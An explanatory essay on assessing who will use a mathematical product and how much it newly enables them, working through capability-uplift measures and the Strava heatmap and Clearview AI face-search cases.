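# Assessing who will use a mathematical product and what it newly enables them to do

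## What the assessment asks and where it comes from

A mathematical product is anything usable whose working part is mathematics, such as a model, an algorithm, a piece of software, a processed dataset or a published theorem. It gives people an ability that some may use in ways its makers never wanted. Assessing a product means working out who will use it, what they will be able to do that they could not do before, and who may end up in control of it. This should be done before the work begins and again before the result is released.

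The questions come, in roughly that form, from the *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works* (2023), which Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller wrote as part of the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Project. The manifesto follows a piece of mathematical work from start to finish in ten stages, or "pillars", the first of which is "Deciding whether to begin". There it tells readers to investigate who will be making use of the product "and what they might now be capable of doing". It warns that control may pass to others once the work is complete, possibly against the maker's will. It also tells readers to play devil's advocate and work out how an irresponsible person or body could deliberately use the product, or any component of it, to do harm.

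Chiodo and Müller meant the document for working teams. Each pillar fills two pages, so that a manager can bring a single one to a meeting, and consists almost entirely of questions. They say they offer no algorithm for ethics and no direct answers. They call the ideas tried and tested, meaning that they have used them in seminars, workshops and consultations with start-ups. They published a later edition (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) after, by their count, nine years of work.

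Most of the manifesto assumes a project with funders, a team and something to deploy. A theorem in a journal often has none of these, but two documents from 2026 go further in extending the duty to such results. One is *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), a write-up of the course on the subject that Chiodo has taught at Cambridge since 2016. He questions whether mathematicians have the right to do whatever they like with a result merely because it is true. He points to responsible disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a weakness before, or instead of, telling everyone. It may apply, he suggests, to number theory that would break an important encryption scheme. In his view, mathematicians who do nothing harmful with a result themselves still have to consider who they are giving it to.

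The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out of a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and it had 4,443 signatories by July 2026. Most of the text deals with AI's effects on mathematical research, such as unreliable proofs, missing credit and distorted incentives. But the last of its eleven recommendations to individual mathematicians is to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research as best they can and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work". This is a large and blunt demand. Another recommendation is to follow the principles of open science, and the Declaration offers no middle course between abandoning work and publishing it in full. The Primer will be more helpful to mathematicians who have already found a way to break a cipher.

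### Measuring what a product adds

The word "now" in the manifesto's question (what might they *now* be capable of?) implies a comparison, which needs a measure. A small example with invented figures is enough to build one.

Suppose an electricity company builds a model that uses half-hourly readings from household meters to estimate the probability that somebody is home in each house at each hour. The company has old meters to replace, and an engineer wastes a trip if nobody is home. Engineers find somebody home on 55 out of 100 visits when the company arranges them by letter and telephone, compared with 80 out of 100 when it schedules them with the model.

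*Capability uplift* is how much better a given user does at a given task with the product than with the best alternative already open to them. What the user could achieve with that alternative is the *baseline*. For one user and one task:

uplift = P(success with the product) − P(success with the best alternative)

For the engineers this comes to 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, or 25 more completed visits in every hundred.

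Without any change to the model, subtracting one of its outputs from 1 gives the probability that the house is empty, and a burglar would pay for a list of these probabilities. This is *dual use*, where the same ability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. *Misuse* is harmful use by anyone who has the product, whether or not the makers had that person in mind. An engineer who robs the houses on his own schedule misuses the model just as much as an outsider who stole a copy of it to do the same.

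An assessor can easily overstate or understate a model's uplift by choosing the wrong baseline. The model looks very powerful if a burglar who has it is compared with one who picks houses at random, but real burglars watch the street, so the proper comparison is with a burglar who does that. If a data broker already sells the same forecasts, the uplift from the company's model is close to zero. The familiar argument that someone else will build it anyway is relevant here, provided someone can show that the alternative exists or soon will. Chiodo and Müller include a similar check in the first pillar, where they ask what would happen if the project did not go ahead.

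The choice of formula matters, as an example with two burglars shows. Each wants to get into an empty house and out again unnoticed. The experienced burglar already does well by watching the street. The beginner does badly, and the model helps him only partly, because he can learn from it when to go but not how to open a door.

| User | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
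|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced burglar | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Beginner | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 4 |

The experienced burglar gains twice as much as the beginner if we measure the gain as a difference. The beginner gains far more if we measure it as a ratio, because his chances quadruple while the experienced burglar's rise by half. Both calculations are correct, but they give opposite rankings of the two users.

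The difference is the better guide for estimating harm, because it counts extra burglaries. If each man makes 100 attempts, the model produces 30 more successes for the experienced burglar and 15 more for the beginner. The expected extra harm from each kind of user is the difference multiplied by the number of attempts and by the harm each success does. The total is the sum over all kinds of user, and beginners may be much more numerous. A ratio on its own can mislead badly when the baseline is tiny. Going from one chance in a million to four in a million is also a fourfold rise, but whether it matters depends on how much harm a success does, which could be anything from a stolen television to an epidemic.

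The difference also has a weakness, because it must be small for anyone who already succeeds most of the time. Someone who succeeds 95 times in 100 without the product can gain at most 0.05 from it. The most dangerous user may therefore show the least uplift. This correctly reflects how little the product adds to what that person could already do, but a low uplift doesn't mean the user is harmless. The simplest safeguard is to report both probabilities so that readers can make whichever comparison they need.

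Success rates also leave out savings of time and money, which are another form of uplift. Suppose the experienced burglar needs ten hours of watching to learn one household's habits, and one hour for the break-in. In eleven hours he makes one attempt, with a 0.60 chance of success. Now suppose he has a list from the model that is exactly as good as his own watching. His chance per house stays at 0.60, so the formula returns an uplift of zero. But he can now make eleven attempts in the same time and expect 6.6 successes instead of 0.6. The formula also leaves out the money he saves if a stolen file costs less than hiring somebody to watch the house. It can account for these savings if the assessor writes the budget into the task, for example by changing "rob a house" to "rob five houses within a week, for under £100".

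Uplift also changes over time. Chiodo gives the example of the Utah Data Center, a storage site that the US National Security Agency was reported to be finishing in 2013, with a capacity of around ten exabytes (ten billion gigabytes). At the time, analysts could search the archive, but it held far more than any group of people could ever read. Large language models can read text in bulk and draw inferences from it, so in Chiodo's view they have made the archive riskier even though its contents are the same. He is describing what has become possible and does not document what the agency actually does. For the meter model, the equivalent might be a cheap program that matches the forecasts to names and photographs. If such a program appeared within a year of the company's assessment, the assessment would no longer be right.

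### Whose hands, and whose houses

The manifesto's phrase "who will be making use of your product" covers people in quite different positions, and it helps to keep them apart.

The intended users are the people or organizations the makers had in mind. In the example, they are the company's schedulers and engineers. Intended users are the easiest to list and usually the only ones named in the project plan.

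Foreseeable other users are people the makers could have identified with a few hours' thought. Burglars would like to know when a given house is empty, but so would debt collectors, the police, a landlord who suspects a tenant of never living there, and a violent man looking for his former wife. Some of these people have lawful reasons, and several could get the information without stealing it, by buying access or asking a friend at the company.

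Later holders get the product after the makers have lost control of it. A rival may buy the company, a contractor may keep a copy, or a thief may take one. The owner can also stay the same in name but change in character. Chiodo gives the example of a benevolent government that builds a surveillance system, which its successor then inherits. He describes the worst such products as "Hard to make, easy to lose, and devastating if lost". Perhaps only a rich and skilled organisation could have created such a tool, but a later holder doesn't have to build it. A later holder who could never have built the product starts from a much lower baseline than the makers did, so an assessor who estimates uplift from the makers' position will tend to underestimate the later holder's uplift.

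All of these people together make up the user population, which means everyone who will in fact be able to use the product.

Outside it are people who never use the product but are affected by it. Here they are the householders, who get shorter waits for an engineer and a higher risk of burglary. Nobody can calculate an uplift for them, since they have no task. They enter the assessment because what others do benefits or harms them, and makers can easily forget them. Chiodo repeats a contrast from an earlier paper with two colleagues: a physician can usually see the patient and ask how the treatment is going, while mathematical work usually affects people far away whom the mathematician never meets. The makers of the meter model would have to seek out the householders.

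### The objection that mathematics is neutral

Many mathematicians would reject this assessment. They see mathematics as a value-free abstraction and hold that the person who uses it to do harm is responsible, not the mathematician. Chiodo believes that most of the profession thinks this way, though he offers no count. The attitude has a long history. *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians* (Müller, Chiodo and Franklin, 2021) cites a clear example from a 1952 issue of the *American Statistician*, in which James Morton sorted statisticians by how much their conduct mattered and wrote of the theorist that "we need not concern ourselves with his conduct".

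There are good arguments against holding mathematicians responsible for harm that others do with their work. A theorem has no purpose, and any harm done with it requires a person who decided to cause it. A rule that made mathematicians answerable for everything anyone later did with their work would also condemn all of mathematics, since people can use even arithmetic to commit crimes.

An exercise from Chiodo's course shows where the argument goes wrong. He gives students a problem in which Alice and Bob exchange encrypted messages and some mathematics shows that an eavesdropper, Eve, can decrypt them, then asks whom they would tell, and what. Knowing nothing more, the students suggest warning Alice and Bob. When he adds that Eve works for a law enforcement agency and suspects the other two of a crime, they suggest telling Eve how to read the messages. When he adds that the country has a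 questionable human rights record and that Alice and Bob are suspected dissidents, the students go back to warning Alice and Bob. The mathematics stays the same throughout, so the objectors are right about the mathematics itself, but the right thing to do with it changes with the circumstances. Telling someone is an act, and the person who does it knows something about those circumstances. Chiodo similarly concedes that there may be objective truths in abstract mathematics, but says that choosing which of them to pursue is a human decision like any other.

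The claim that only users are answerable also describes the law poorly. Former prisoners and a dead prisoner's family sued James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, the psychologists whom the CIA paid to design its interrogation methods. In August 2017 a federal judge sent the suit to trial, and ten days later the two men settled on confidential terms while denying responsibility (ACLU of Washington, 2017). No court therefore ruled on whether a designer is liable. According to the ACLU's *CIA Torture Psychologists Settle Lawsuit* (2017), a release from the civil liberties group that brought the suit, the two also tortured prisoners themselves, so they were not purely designers.

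The European Union's 2024 AI Act is firmer on this point. It separates "providers", roughly those who develop an AI system and put it on the market, from "deployers", who use one. (Chiodo relies on the same distinction, though one sentence of the Primer has "deployers" where he clearly means "providers".) Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, high-risk AI systems must have a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. This process must include estimating and evaluating the risks that may emerge in intended use "and under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". A company that builds and sells such a system but never runs it must therefore still consider the people who will misuse it.

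The duty is narrower than it first appears. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, whether harmful or not, that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the electricity company advertised its model to debt collectors, their use of it would count as intended, however much harm it did. The company would still have to assess the risks, but under the half of the clause that covers intended use.

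The text of Article 9 can be read either way on whether a provider must act on the risks of misuse once it has evaluated them. Article 9(2)(d) calls for measures against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use. But paragraph 5 calls for reducing the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2, which includes misuse. Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through design, development or adequate technical information, and any remaining risk need only be "judged to be acceptable". Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the provider should describe in the instructions for use any foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks. It adds that dealing with such misuse should not require the provider to give the system extra training.

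None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, which writes for the leasing trade, whose credit-scoring software is on the high-risk list. A tool for scheduling meter visits would probably fall outside the rules. So would a theorem, because the Act defines an AI system as "machine-based". The Act is good evidence that legislators reject the neutrality objection for one class of products, but it places no legal duty on someone writing a paper on number theory.

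The part of the objection that survives concerns foresight. Müller and his colleagues, who want a code of ethics for the whole discipline, accept that pure research raises fewer and less urgent ethical issues than applied work because its consequences, though occasionally large, are generally more remote and harder to predict. This seems right. If nobody can name a user or a task, there are no probabilities to put into the formula, and an honest assessor can only record that and reassess later. The Leiden signatories ask mathematicians only to do this to the best of their abilities, and the AI Act requires them to consider only what is reasonably foreseeable. The electricity company's carelessness does not make the burglar less guilty, and users of mathematics likewise remain responsible for what they do.

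But the allowance for pure research depends on the purpose of the work, not the field. Müller and colleagues point out that number theory, which universities classify as pure mathematics, has applications in cryptography, and that the same expert may study a topic for its own sake at one time and apply it at another. A much faster way of factoring large whole numbers would be beautiful number theory, but it would also have users and tasks immediately, because RSA, a standard system for encrypting and signing data, is secure only as long as factoring stays hard.

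## Strava's activity map and the secret bases it revealed

The fitness company Strava has published a real product with much the same flaw as the imaginary electricity company's meter model. Strava runs a social network on which runners, cyclists and swimmers record their routes by GPS and compare times. On 1 November 2017 it released a new version of its Global Heatmap, on which a path glows more brightly the more often Strava's users have followed it. The map drew on a billion activities and three trillion recorded positions, according to Trend Micro's *Strava Publishes Heatmap, Inadvertently Exposes Military Sites*. Strava left out users' names, and anybody with a web browser could view the map.

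Grootens (2020), in *Blind maps and blue dots*, a thesis on map design, describes how Strava made the map. The company discarded movements fast enough to be by car or plane, divided the world into small square tiles and added up the activity in each. A single worldwide brightness scale would have shown only the most popular places, so Strava adjusted the contrast in each area to make quieter regions visible too. It said it thought the result looked "really nice". With this adjustment, a handful of people jogging in a desert could show up on the same map as the crowds in Central Park.

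The map's intended users were athletes. A mountain biker writing in Singletracks' *What's New* had used earlier versions for years to find obscure trails. Strava had also been selling route data to city transport departments since 2014, and Grootens suspects the map was mainly an advertisement for that business. Cities do benefit from the heatmap, which *A global framework to estimate urban spatial cycling patterns* (2026) uses to work out where people cycle.

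### What a reader could learn from the map

On 27 January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a student at the Australian National University, pointed out on Twitter that US bases were easy to spot on Strava's activity map. The map had been online for nearly three months by then, and nobody can say who had noticed before him. His article *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, lists secret American outposts, French bases in the Sahel, UN peacekeeping bases in the Congo and the flight deck of a British aircraft carrier. Bases stood out because they contrasted with their surroundings. In Europe and North America tracks cover everything, but in a war zone, as Fortune (2018) explained, soldiers and aid workers are almost the only people likely to wear costly fitness trackers.

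The map also showed activity inside the bases. Chiodo mentions internal paths at Area 51 in the United States and at Britain's Trident nuclear weapons site. Brightness indicated how often people used each path, so Ruser could infer which parts of a base were busiest and would make the best targets.

Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018), a guide from a group of open-source investigators, shows that the map revealed less new information than the headlines suggested. Local reporters had already covered most of the "secret" sites, and satellite pictures showed most of them. A suspicious geometric pattern in the Nevada desert turned out to be the Burning Man festival. One of the largest Russian camps near Ukraine barely appeared, although thousands of soldiers had passed through it, because the app's users were disproportionately Western.

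An intelligence service with its own satellites therefore learned little about where bases were, though it may have learned something about routines. A militia gained more. FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map* quotes a *Guardian* report on a base whose layout was visible on Strava but which did not appear on Google's or Apple's satellite views. Ruser writes that such details would otherwise be impossible to discover, which is probably too strong, since a militia can watch a gate or bribe a cook. But those methods are slow and dangerous, and the militia would have to repeat them at every base. With the map, it could search a whole country in an afternoon for free. Most of the uplift comes from this reduction in time and risk, which nobody has measured.

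The map also endangered many people who had never used the app. If 20 of the 200 soldiers at an outpost wear trackers, their activity on the map reveals the location of the other 180, and of any interpreters and kitchen staff.

### Repairs and further leaks

According to Ruser, Strava removed some data from sensitive areas such as Syria and Iraq. After two US senators wrote to its chief executive, James Quarles, the company also changed the map, as Cycling Weekly's *Strava updates heatmap that revealed locations of military bases* describes. People now had to log in to see street-level detail. Strava would redraw the map every month, so that people who opted out would disappear at the next update. Paths with very little activity would stay off the map until several different people had used them. These repairs are modest, because a basic account is free, so the login stops almost nobody,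 and a monthly update doesn't affect copies people have already saved.

The US defence secretary ordered a review of fitness apps and trackers, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Strava Fitness App’s Global Heatmap Reveals Sensitive Locations*. The military eventually banned them for some personnel, CPO Magazine reports. British commanders reminded soldiers of the dangers.

Strava's users also post individual workouts, often under their own names, and the later leaks came from these rather than from the heatmap. *Fitness app Strava gives away location of Biden, Trump and other leaders* (Corbet, 2024) reports that the French newspaper *Le Monde* showed in October 2024 that it could follow Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other leaders through their bodyguards' accounts. The US Secret Service told the paper that it did not think its protection had suffered. According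 to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the reporters uploaded a fake run at a place where hardly anyone but President Macron's guards would exercise, and Strava listed the other people who had run there. Once the reporters had identified a guard, they could work out where Macron would stay on his travels.

In January 2025 *Le Monde* reported on Île Longue, the base near Brest that is home to France's four nuclear-armed submarines. Mezha.Media's *Secret data on submarines accidentally disclosed through Strava jogging app in France* (2025) says that more than 450 Strava users had been active there over ten years, many with public profiles in their real names. NDTV describes three officers whose accounts all stopped showing activity on 3 February and resumed on 25 March, which revealed the dates of a patrol. The base had phone checkpoints at its entrance, but smartwatches got through,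 according to *Strava* (2026), a timeline of such leaks by the running blog the5krunner.

Despite the warnings, a French sailor posted a seven-kilometre run from the Mediterranean on 13 March 2026, probably aboard the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* or one of its escorts, as Gizmodo's *Strava’s Fitness App Exposed the Real-Time Location of a French Aircraft Carrier* reports. Macron had already announced that the carrier group was going to the eastern Mediterranean, so the run added the group's specific position. The French general staff replied that the post broke its guidelines and that it regularly reminds sailors of them. *Le Monde* then counted 18,599 Strava users at around 100 French military sites, according to The European Conservative's *Strava Tracks 18,000 French Military Personnel*.

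### Why removing names could not help

Leaving out names does not protect even individuals very well. In *Heat Marks the Spot*, Childs, Nolting and Das (2023) tried to find the home addresses of Strava users from the nameless heatmap. They took almost half a million screenshots covering Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina, and wrote software to find spots where a bright trail left the road at a house. They then used Strava's search function to list users by town, and checked the results against public voter records. Of the 11,165 users they could check, 31.7% lived within 100 metres of one of these spots. Some of those matches were luck, since only 17 of the 20 they examined by hand showed a clear trail from the house. An attacker would also have to visit every candidate house in town, and would usually fail. Still, the researchers found that a single person's trail could be clearly visible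 in places with few users, five years after Strava promised to hide little-used paths. Either the threshold for hiding them was very low or it did not work as described.

Much stronger protection for individuals exists. *Differential privacy* is a limit, set by a parameter ε (epsilon), on how far one person's data can change the output of a calculation. The calculation has to include some randomness, usually noise added to the result. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other does not. For every set S of possible outputs,

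P(output in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without the person)

and the same must hold with the two datasets swapped. (A common looser version, which Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *CS 591*, teach, adds a small constant to the right-hand side.) A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so an output that had a 10% chance without your data has at most about an 11% chance with it.

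Each of 200 soldiers added to the dataset may multiply the probability by up to e^0.1, so together they may multiply it by up to e^20, or about 485 million. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) gives the general rule, e^(nε) for a group of n people. If a bright patch had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at some spot in an empty desert, it could be certain to appear there with the garrison present, and Strava would still have kept its guarantee to every soldier.

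A loose limit does not prove that a map would give the base away, but an example shows how one could. Suppose Strava publishes the number of users in each square of a grid, counts each person in only one square, and adds the standard noise for ε = 0.1. The noise is typically about 10 users in either direction, which is enough to hide a lone runner. But the garrison's square would show about 200 users while the empty squares around it would show about 0, and only about one empty square in 44,000 would exceed 100 by chance. To give the whole garrison the protection that ε = 0.1 gives one person, Strava would have to set ε at 0.0005. The noise would then be about 2,000 users per square, which would hide most country trails as well.

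Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) point out in *Attribute Privacy* that differential privacy was never meant to hide facts about a population, and that its guarantee for groups is meaningful only when the group is small relative to the dataset. Two hundred soldiers are a tiny fraction of Strava's users, but each square on the map is a small dataset of its own, and the soldiers are the only users in theirs.

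*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes differential privacy as a promise to each person whose data a study uses that "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise", by allowing that use. A soldier who has never worn a tracker has no data in the set, so the promise holds perfectly for him, with ε equal to zero, even though the map still shows where he sleeps.

Newer work does not solve this problem. *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups* (Fitzsimons, 2026) shows how to give each member of a large group stronger protection by allowing more error in large counts. But the error must stay within a fixed proportion of the true count, so if that proportion is small, a garrison of 200 still appears as roughly 200. Zhang and colleagues offer methods for hiding a chosen fact about a whole dataset, but the data's owner must first specify the fact. Strava would have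 needed to know which facts about which places were secret, and armies do not disclose that.

### Strava's opt-out defence

BetaNews' *Strava says military users should opt out of heatmap feature* (2018) reports that Strava first responded by saying that users had chosen to share their locations and that military users could opt out. Quarles later told Reuters, according to a summary by the privacy association IAPP, that people record an activity for the express purpose "of analyzing it or sharing it". Those are different purposes, since a soldier who records his runs to see whether he is getting faster has not asked to appear on a world map.

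The defence has some merit, because armies have rules about sharing locations and an officer can order a soldier to take off a watch, which Strava cannot. But sharing with the heatmap was on by default, and Grootens notes that most people never change the setting. The senators complained that opting out was very difficult. Chiodo counts seven privacy settings, some of which users could change only in a browser. In February 2018 Strava moved the heatmap switch to the first page of the privacy settings, Athletic Business reports, but left it on by default. The US Army had given fitness trackers to some of its soldiers in 2013.

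Even a simple, well-known opt-out setting would have failed, because each user decides alone whether to share information that concerns everyone on the base. Bellingcat found that one soldier's patrol path could be visible. Suppose that 20 of the 200 soldiers at an outpost wear trackers, and that each of the 20 has a 90% chance of opting out, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 opt out is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the outpost has about an 88% chance of staying on the map. The 180 soldiers without trackers cannot opt out at all.

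### What Strava could have published instead

Hiding little-used paths, as Strava later promised to do, helps conceal a base when only a few people there share their activity. In the example, a rule that hid any path with fewer than three users would cut the outpost's chance of appearing from 88% to 32%. The rule would not hide a base where all 20 people share. Raising the threshold to hundreds would hide that base too, but it would also remove the obscure trails that the mountain bikers wanted.

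Strava could instead have left out whole regions with few users. In a letter quoted in Business Insider's *Strava CEO responds*, Quarles blamed sharing "in areas without other activity density", and the company could have measured density before release with the data it already had. Leaving out central Syria would have affected few athletes. The omitted regions would have had to be large, because a small gap around a base would reveal its location. This would have hidden most of what Ruser found, but not sites in countries with many users, such as the Trident site.

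Delaying the release of activity data helps protect locations that soon change, such as a ship's. Delay would not have hidden the bases, since the 2017 map already pooled two years of activity and the bases were still where the map showed them. But if Strava had held back the sailor's run for a week, the run would have been of little use to anyone looking for the carrier.

If sharing had been off until users switched it on, far fewer soldiers would have appeared on the map by accident. The map would also have shown less activity, and Strava would have had less data to sell. Grootens puts the price to cities at €0.80 a year for each member tracked. An opt-in setting doesn't protect soldiers without trackers any better than an opt-out setting does, so it would have worked best combined with the regional blanks.

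Strava could also have given transport departments detailed data for their own cities and given the public a much coarser map. That would have been a form of graded access, in which groups get different abilities after checks on who they are and what they need. Paying customers can misuse a product too, however.

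## Face search software: who got it and what they did with it

Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face search software, has always required users to log in, whereas anyone with a browser could open Strava's map. Clearview can choose its users, log every search and close any account. Its record is therefore a useful test of how much harm a maker can prevent by controlling access.

A Clearview user uploads a photograph of a stranger and gets back similar faces from the web, with the addresses of the pages where they appeared. The mathematics behind this is a nearest-neighbour search. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, often called a faceprint. Its makers train it until two photographs of the same person give nearly the same list and photographs of different people give lists far apart. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but suppose for simplicity that the stranger's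 photograph becomes just three, (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). A stored photograph with the list (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) lies at a straight-line distance of 0.14, and another with (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) lies at 1.07. The software would show the user the first and not the second.

Clearview copied its photographs from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and many other sites. It had about 3 billion in early 2020 and now advertises more than 60 billion, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. The company also spent nearly a million dollars trying to buy 390 million arrest photos, according to court records reported in 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*.

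### What a search adds

In October 2018 John Catsimatidis, who owns a chain of New York grocery stores, saw his daughter walk into a restaurant with a man he didn't recognise. He had a waiter photograph the man, then ran the picture through Clearview on his phone. Within seconds he had pictures of the man and knew he was a venture capitalist from San Francisco, according to The Irish Times' *Clearview*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Catsimatidis could have asked his daughter, but without the software, someone who wanted to identify a stranger secretly would have had to show the picture around or hire a detective, which could take days and might well fail.

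Hoan Ton-That, one of Clearview's founders, argues that the app only does what other search engines do, except that the user starts from a face instead of a name. That is a fair description, and the uplift comes from this change. People who post pictures under their own names have always been easy to find for anyone who knew the name, but Clearview also lets anyone who can photograph them in the street find them.

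Police start with more capability than other users. Chicago's force already had a program that searched its own mugshots, and it told BuzzFeed News that it tried Clearview when that program found nothing. Clearview mostly added the ability to search for suspects the force had never photographed. It was cheap, at $49,875 for 30 people over two years, or about $830 per person per year.

How often a search succeeds is much less clear. In an internal test in 2019, Clearview's software correctly identified all 834 federal and state legislators whose faces it received, but politicians have many photos online. *Closed Case Summary* (Myerberg, 2021), an official finding on a Seattle police officer who had signed up on his own, reports that he recalled about 30 searches for real cases and one match. He passed the match to another agency and never heard whether it was right. One officer's memory is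 weak evidence, though it comes from actual casework. A detective with no other lead might still think a 1-in-30 chance of a match is worth a few seconds.

### The stated customers and the actual ones

In February 2020 Ton-That said on television that the software was "strictly for law enforcement", and the company said it was focusing on the United States and Canada. Later that month BuzzFeed News published an analysis of internal logs from an unnamed source. People at 2,228 organisations in 27 countries had opened accounts and run nearly 500,000 searches. More than 200 of the organisations were companies. Macy's, a paying customer, had run over 6,000 searches and Kohl's more than 2,000. The logs also included 46 financial institutions, two high schools, a research centre in Saudi Arabia and the sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates. Clearview's lawyer replied that the "illegally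 obtained" information contained numerous inaccuracies, but did not list them. Around the same time the company confirmed to Fortune (2020) that hackers had stolen its client list.

Most of these organisations had never bought anything. Clearview handed out free trials, usually for 30 days, and encouraged officers to invite colleagues. Many employers didn't know their staff were using the software. Home Depot, where five accounts had run nearly 100 searches, asked the reporters why they thought it was a client. The New York police had run more than 11,000 searches, the most of any organisation on the list, but denied any formal relationship with the company. SPLC's *Hard Right-Linked Clearview AI Asked NYPD to Woo Non-Profit* (2022) describes emails showing that Ton-That had signed a contract for a trial there, which ran from December 2018 to March 2019, and that officers kept using the software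 afterwards. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, cancelled their subscription and banned the app because Clearview would not fully comply with an audit, but some of their officers then signed up for free trials.

Investors and friends of the founders had logins too, and used them at parties and on dates. Ton-That described these accounts as part of ordinary due diligence. Catsimatidis also tried a Clearview system in one of his shops to spot known shoplifters, after a run of Häagen-Dazs thefts.

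An assessor who relied on Clearview's description would have listed North American detectives and missed the shops, banks, schools, foreign governments and party guests. Clearview had no excuse for missing them, because their names were in its logs.

### The 2022 settlement

No federal law regulated face recognition when the client list came out. But Illinois had a Biometric Information Privacy Act, and the ACLU and several other groups sued Clearview under it in 2020. According to the entry *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc* in DAIL, a database of AI lawsuits, Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its work and that the Act did not cover photographs. The two sides settled in May 2022.

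The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most businesses and private individuals in the United States access to its faceprint database. PetaPixel's *Clearview AI Banned from Selling Face Database to Private Companies* (2022) reports that the ban covers both free and paid access, with narrow exceptions. Clearview also agreed to a five-year ban on giving access to state and local bodies in Illinois, including the police, according to TechHQ's *Clearview AI*. That ban ends in 2027.

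The settlement changed less than the ACLU's announcement of a "big win" suggests. It formalised steps Clearview had already taken, according to a Verge report reproduced by Techyes. It also left the company free to keep adding photographs and to sell to federal agencies and police outside Illinois, which were already its main market. The database held 20 billion pictures in the month of the settlement, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2022), and has roughly tripled since.

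### Misuse and wider use by permitted customers

Clearview requires police to enter a case number before each search. Between April and December 2023 an officer in Evansville, Indiana, typed in the number of a real incident and searched for people who had nothing to do with it. American City & County's *Evansville police to add safeguards after officer's 'misuse' of AI software* (2024) quotes his chief as saying he was using the tool for "social purposes". The officer received a 21-day unpaid suspension and resigned before the city's police commission could decide whether to dismiss him.

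The department discovered the misuse almost by accident in March 2024, when it checked how much each officer used the software to decide how many licences to renew. According to the chief's statement in Evansville Police Department's *EPD Chief Phillip Smith Accepts Officer Resignation for Misconduct* (2024), one officer had run far more searches than his casework could explain, and most of his pictures came from social media instead of security cameras. The review would probably have missed an officer who had looked up only one former girlfriend. In a similar case in Milwaukee, prosecutors accused an officer of searching a network of number-plate cameras more than 120 times for someone he was dating. Biometric Update's *Milwaukee cops misuse of Flock ALPR undercuts case for facial recognition use* reports that the investigation began when a driver noticed the searches in public records.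 People can check such records for their own number plate, but it is hard to see how they could check for their face.

Immigration agencies, by contrast, use Clearview as a matter of official policy. According to the 2020 logs, staff at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had already run more than 8,000 searches. The agency said then that it mainly used face recognition to investigate child exploitation and other online crime. ICE now has a $9.2 million contract, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026).

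In June 2025, Customs and Border Protection bought access for two Border Patrol sectors for a total of $45,000. In February 2026 it ordered 15 one-year licences, costing $225,000, for its National Targeting Center and intelligence units. The stated purposes are "tactical targeting", meaning the intelligence and vetting work behind enforcement decisions, and "strategic counter-network analysis". Biometric Update found this in procurement records, but could not determine whether the agency had completed the privacy review that its department's rules normally require.

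An outsider can tell from such records what the agencies bought, but not whom their agents searched for. A customer who got the tool for one task can use it for another without a new sale or check. That is enough for an assessment, though readers will disagree about whether the new uses count as misuse. The tool may also change. Baker (2026), in a post on the Open Rights Group's server, pointed to a *WIRED* report that Clearview is testing a police tool that links a face to the person's wider online activity.

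### False matches

Police can also do serious harm with the software while trying to use it properly. Face search needs a cut-off distance, below which it reports two faces as a possible match, and sometimes two different people fall below it. The false-match rate, f, is the proportion of comparisons between different people in which this happens. In a database with N photographs of people other than the one the police want,

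expected wrong candidates per search = N × f

A rate of 1 in 10 million would be excellent for a phone that compares each face with its owner's. But over a billion faces it gives 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 wrong candidates in every search. At the same rate, Clearview's 3 billion photographs of 2020 would give 300, and its present 60 billion would give 6,000. (The rate is only an illustration, and many of the 6,000 pictures would show the same people, since the database holds about seven for every person alive.)

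Clearview could tighten the cut-off as the database grows. To get back to 100 wrong candidates among 60 billion, it would need a false-match rate of 1 in 600 million. But a tighter cut-off also rejects more correct matches, especially from blurred security footage. The software could instead show only the closest few faces, but this wouldn't make the top result more reliable, because the best lookalike resembles the suspect more closely as the database grows.

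A bigger database is also more likely to contain the person the police want. But once it contains most plausible suspects, that probability can't rise much further, while the number of wrong candidates keeps growing in proportion to the database's size. Adding more people then makes the tool riskier without making it much more useful.

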